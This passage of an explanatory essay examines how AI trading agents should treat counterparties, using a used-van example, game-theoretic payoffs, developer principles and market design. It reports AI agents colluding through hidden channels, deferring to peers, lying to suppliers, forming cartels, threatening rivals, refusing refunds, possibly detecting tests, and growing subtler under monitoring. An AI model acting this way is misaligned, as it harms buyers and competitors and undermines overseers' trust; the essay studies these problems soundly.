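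A false prior may not last. An agent that deals fairly can't learn from its own trades which buyers it could have cheated, but it might learn this from inspection records or from further training on sales data. Until then, it will forecast poorly. For example, if a dealer asked it how much money to set aside for complaints, its figure would be too high.

A developer could have the agent keep two sets of estimates of its counterparties, an accurate one for forecasts and a weighted one for deciding how to behave. The second set would then be a rule about conduct rather than a belief, and the developer could state that rule directly.

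*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, says that training even a narrow behavior often changes a model's wider understanding of what it is. An agent trained to be fair because buyers punish cheating might therefore conclude that fairness doesn't matter when they can't.

### Extra weight on copies

In the same example, with grim-trigger buyers still at 30%, the agent deals fairly if it thinks at least 23% of buyers are copies. This option can also work in one-off trades if the agent expects more than half of its counterparties to be copies and treats its own choice as evidence of theirs. Some small models don't reason this way and defect even against an exact copy.

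The main danger is collusion between rival shops whose agents expect each other to think alike. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes related behavior outside trade. OpenAI's agents coordinated through hidden channels during a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. OpenAI believes that training the agents to work under an orchestrating agent was an important reason they deferred to one another. Anderson warns that such strong deference makes large-scale collusion more likely.

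A developer could apply the extra weight only between buyers and sellers, not between competitors. This would be hard to enforce when one firm is both another's supplier and its rival.

Asking "What if everybody does that?", which philosophers call universalization, may be a better way to get the same benefit because it requires no false belief about who the counterparty is. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* cites a 2024 study by Piatti and others in which considering this question led language-model agents to more sustainable outcomes. The agent would have to count customers among those affected, or it might conclude that a cartel is fine because every seller gains.

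### Caution across all plausible mixes

A cautious agent considers every plausible mix of counterparties, rather than relying on a single prior, and chooses the policy with the best worst case. Suppose the share of exploitable buyers could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, and the rest could be any mix of buyers who play tit for tat and buyers who play grim trigger. Tit for tat earns the agent 30 in every case, while always hiding could earn as little as 17.6 and testing as little as 15.9. The agent therefore chooses tit for tat, and it doesn't need any false beliefs to deal fairly.

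But this caution protects the principal, and buyers benefit only by coincidence. If the agent could rule out grim trigger, testing would earn it at least 31.2 in every remaining case, so it would test every buyer. Considering worse possibilities can also hurt buyers. In a market where every buyer always hides faults, tit for tat earns 9 and always hiding earns 10. An agent that has to allow for such a market would hide every fault, because always hiding has the better worst case.

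A developer can exclude such extreme cases, but the result then depends on which cases it leaves out. It could also have the agent consider the worst case for the buyer as well as for the principal. Fair dealing would then be clearly better, since an exploitable buyer earns 30 from an honest agent and nothing from one that always hides. However, this works by making the agent care about buyers, which changes its values rather than its beliefs.

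### A rule against exploitation

A fixed rule could require the agent to disclose known faults, say nothing false and refuse any gain the counterparty would reject if it understood the situation. The agent could still bargain hard over price. It would follow the rule whatever it believed about the counterparty, including in one-off trades.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, which can fail in unforeseen situations. They make exceptions, including when the lack of a firm commitment would give others a reason to manipulate the model. Trading seems to be such a case, because a principal can profit by persuading its agent that the buyers deserve bad treatment.

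In the example with 60% exploitable buyers, the rule costs the principal 5.2 per relationship, or about 15% of what the agent could have earned. *Project Swap* offers limited evidence of how large this loss is in practice. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) reports that Anthropic told half the agents in its book market to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from Anthropic's cheapest model to its more powerful Opus made about six times as much difference. According to *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, some cooperative agents deliberately accepted books that their principals had ranked lower so that everyone could take one home.

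That instruction required more than a rule against exploitation would, because the agents made sacrifices for people they had no need to protect. But used books have few hidden faults, and a dealer selling worn gearboxes could lose much more by being honest.

Counterparties might also pose as naive. A professional buyer could claim after a sale that it had not understood the terms, and demand a refund. This works only if the rule gives naive parties special treatment. If an agent discloses the same facts to everyone, buyers gain nothing by acting confused. The problem is harder when no fact is hidden, for example when a weak agent offers far too much for a bicycle. To apply the rule in that case, the seller has to judge what the buyer understands, and a buyer that is good at pretending can mislead it.

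The rule also prevents the agent from playing tit for tat, which would mean hiding a fault in return, but the agent can still stop trading. If not trading is worth 0 to both sides, an attacker that always hides faults gains 5 once and then nothing, compared with 30 from an honest relationship. This is a stronger deterrent than tit for tat, but if an attacker hides faults anyway, the agent earns nothing from it, whereas tit for tat would have earned 9. The agent should also allow for accidents, or it will lose good customers over honest mistakes.

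A rule of this kind, combined with an accurate prior, appears to be the best choice on the four tests. The prior helps the agent recognize cheats and predict prices, and the rule prevents it from using that knowledge against people who can't defend themselves.

### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and colleagues distinguish Claude's principals from third parties, whose interests Claude should also take into account. They want Claude to almost never lie to or actively deceive anyone, though it may keep its opinions to itself. A Claude agent selling the van therefore shouldn't tell the buyer that the gearbox is sound. It is less clear whether staying silent about the gearbox counts as active deception.

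They also argue that Claude is in "an unusually repeated game" because it talks to so many people, so a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in Claude everywhere. This gives Claude a reason to be honest even with a buyer who will never return. But the reputation at stake is mainly Claude's and Anthropic's, so a dealer may not care about it, and a lie that nobody discovers doesn't damage it.

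Written principles don't guarantee good behavior. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Claude Opus 5.5 lied to simulated suppliers about what their rivals charged, which the constitution's standard of honesty seems to rule out.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The revision has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

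A sale clearly affects the buyer, so care and honesty would both favor disclosing the fault, but faithfulness to a dealer that wants it hidden could favor concealing it. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and considers them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

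An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists the risk that a third party misleads the model, for instance by hiding malicious instructions in a website. A trading agent needs protection against such deception as well as a duty to treat its counterparty fairly.

Anthropic is reportedly seeking more specific guidance. Colliander cites an October 2026 Financial Times report that the company has asked law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Anthropic is considering how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". It has also explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. 凤凰网 adds that Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for dealings between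 models, and that the company declined to comment.

How suspicious an agent should be depends partly on what prior it should have about its counterparties. The reports give no figures and don't describe how Anthropic would test whether an agent had become too suspicious.

### The duties of human agents

Human agents owe most of their duties to their clients. According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers note that a US stockbroker must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, and a test of whether they have understood their clients. These measures would help a client with a weak agent but would do little for the buyer of the van.

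Lawyers also have some duties to the other side. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from making false statements of material fact to third parties. The rules generally don't require lawyers to volunteer facts that would help the other side, and a claim about what a client would accept usually counts as ordinary bargaining.

An agent held to this standard could not describe the gearbox as sound, but it might be free to say nothing about it, and it could overstate the lowest price it would accept. The constitution is stricter about misstating that price, and a rule against exploitation would be stricter about staying silent on the gearbox. Copying the legal profession would therefore protect naive buyers less than either of these would.

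### Ways to instill an assumption or a rule

Developers can train an agent against the mix of counterparties they want it to expect. A mixed pool can lead learning agents to cooperate with one another, but an agent rewarded only for profit will also learn to exploit any naive partners in the pool. Removing those partners would deprive the agent of practice at exploiting them, though a capable agent might still work out how to exploit people once it meets them.

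A safer design would presumably keep naive partners in the pool and count their earnings in the agent's reward. With the van payoffs, honesty would maximize that reward only if the partners' earnings had a weight above two-thirds.

Training agents against attackers may also make them misbehave. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist adversarial agents, it lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena. Anthropic attributed this behavior to that training and to other business-specific training. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training. But Opus 4.8 also fell for scam suppliers, so leaving them out may have made it easier to exploit. Because Anthropic removed both kinds of training together, the comparison can't show which one caused the misconduct.

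A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, like those Anthropic wrote for *Project Deal*. A developer can use one to describe the expected counterparties in a sentence and correct that description in minutes. But a car dealer using the agent can just as easily add that most buyers never check the gearbox. A prompt is therefore a reasonable place for a forecast about counterparties, but not for a protection that the agent's principal would profit from removing.

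**Written principles.** A developer can train a model on a document such as the constitution, and this training affects every agent that runs on the model. Askell and colleagues think a few well-understood rules combined with judgment work better in new situations than unexplained constraints. By that reasoning, a developer should explain to the model why exploitation is wrong even when it is profitable. The developer would also have to prevent principals from overriding the rule against exploitation.

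### Testing what an agent has learned

The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that testing models on more prisoner's dilemmas is unlikely to help. The game appears in the models' training data, irrelevant changes in wording affect their responses, and they may detect that they are being tested. The results can also be falsely reassuring if a model cooperates because it is bad at strategy.

The foundation proposes measuring individual capabilities (what an agent can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). Researchers would study how each property affects how interactions turn out, and how strongly a given agent has it. The foundation lists 27 properties from a 2025 workshop and doesn't claim that all of them are desirable. One is an agent's "baseline assumptions" about the unknown properties of other agents, which is close to a prior. The foundation suggests that these assumptions may heavily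 influence how easy the agent is to exploit.

The next table pairs some of the listed properties with tests for the dealer's agent. The tests are inferences.

| Property | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Baseline assumptions | Ask the agent how many buyers skip inspections, then compare its answer with the share implied by its choices |
| Trustworthiness assessment | See whether it can tell honest buyers from attackers in past conversations |
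| Theory of mind | See whether it can predict which buyers would notice a fault |
| Impartiality | Offer the same van to naive buyers, retaliators and copies, and compare the terms |
| Exploitability | Have buyers lie, pose as naive or falsely claim to be copies |

Measuring an agent's ability to recognize buyers separately from how it treats them matters most for naive buyers. An agent may treat naive buyers fairly only because it can't recognize them, and a more capable model could recognize them and treat them worse. If an agent recognizes them easily and still offers them the same terms, that is much better evidence that it is following a rule or acting on a value.

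The foundation also recommends distinguishing agents that follow a norm only to avoid consequences from those that would follow it anyway. In the van case, researchers could remove repeat business, reviews and refunds, and see whether the agent still discloses faults.

The foundation acknowledges that this approach depends on choosing and defining the right properties, so it suggests using full simulations to check whether agents with a given set of properties behave as predicted. Developers should probably keep some of these tests out of training. Anderson warns that if misconduct earns a high reward, adding a language model to watch for it may only teach the agent to be more subtle.

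### Changing the market instead

Contracts can make an agent's prior almost irrelevant. Suppose a seller that hides a fault faces an expected penalty of *x*, the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Against an honest buyer, hiding earns 5 − *x* and disclosing earns 3. Against a dishonest one, hiding earns 1 − *x* and disclosing earns nothing. If *x* is more than 2, disclosing is better whatever mix of buyers the seller expects, even in a one-off trade. *CoopEval*'s agents likewise cooperated more when they could agree on payments than when they could only see one another's records.

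But a naive buyer may never discover the fault, in which case the penalty doesn't apply. If one hidden fault in ten comes to light, the penalty has to exceed 20. An independent inspection would make discovery more likely and allow a smaller penalty. Enforcement also requires someone to be responsible for the agent's promises. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* raises the questions of whether a principal has authorized a particular deal and who should bear the loss from a bad bargain or an invented detail. In *Project Deal*, one agent bought its principal a snowboard that the person already owned.

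Reputation works by making other customers retaliate on a victim's behalf. In the van example, always cheating an exploitable buyer earns the agent 20 more than dealing fairly. If a customer who hears about the cheating responds by hiding faults in every later trade, the agent earns 10 from that customer instead of 30. Cheating is therefore unprofitable if each exploited buyer leads more than one other customer, on average, to retaliate. A shared record can produce this retaliation only if someone detects the fault and other customers read the record.

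Identifying traders can help or harm naive parties, depending on who is identified. Buyers can avoid cheats if they can see which firm is behind an agent and how it has behaved. But an agent that can see which buyers are naive can single them out, which raises its earnings from 35.2 to 42 in the earlier example. A marketplace could require sellers' agents to identify themselves while hiding buyers' histories from them.

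Other proposals concern the design of whole markets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions that allocate resources fairly among agents, as part of a deliberately designed economy. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) argues that a few platforms may each govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between them. He favors several institutions with different powers, and asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents could reach someone able to remedy the harm.
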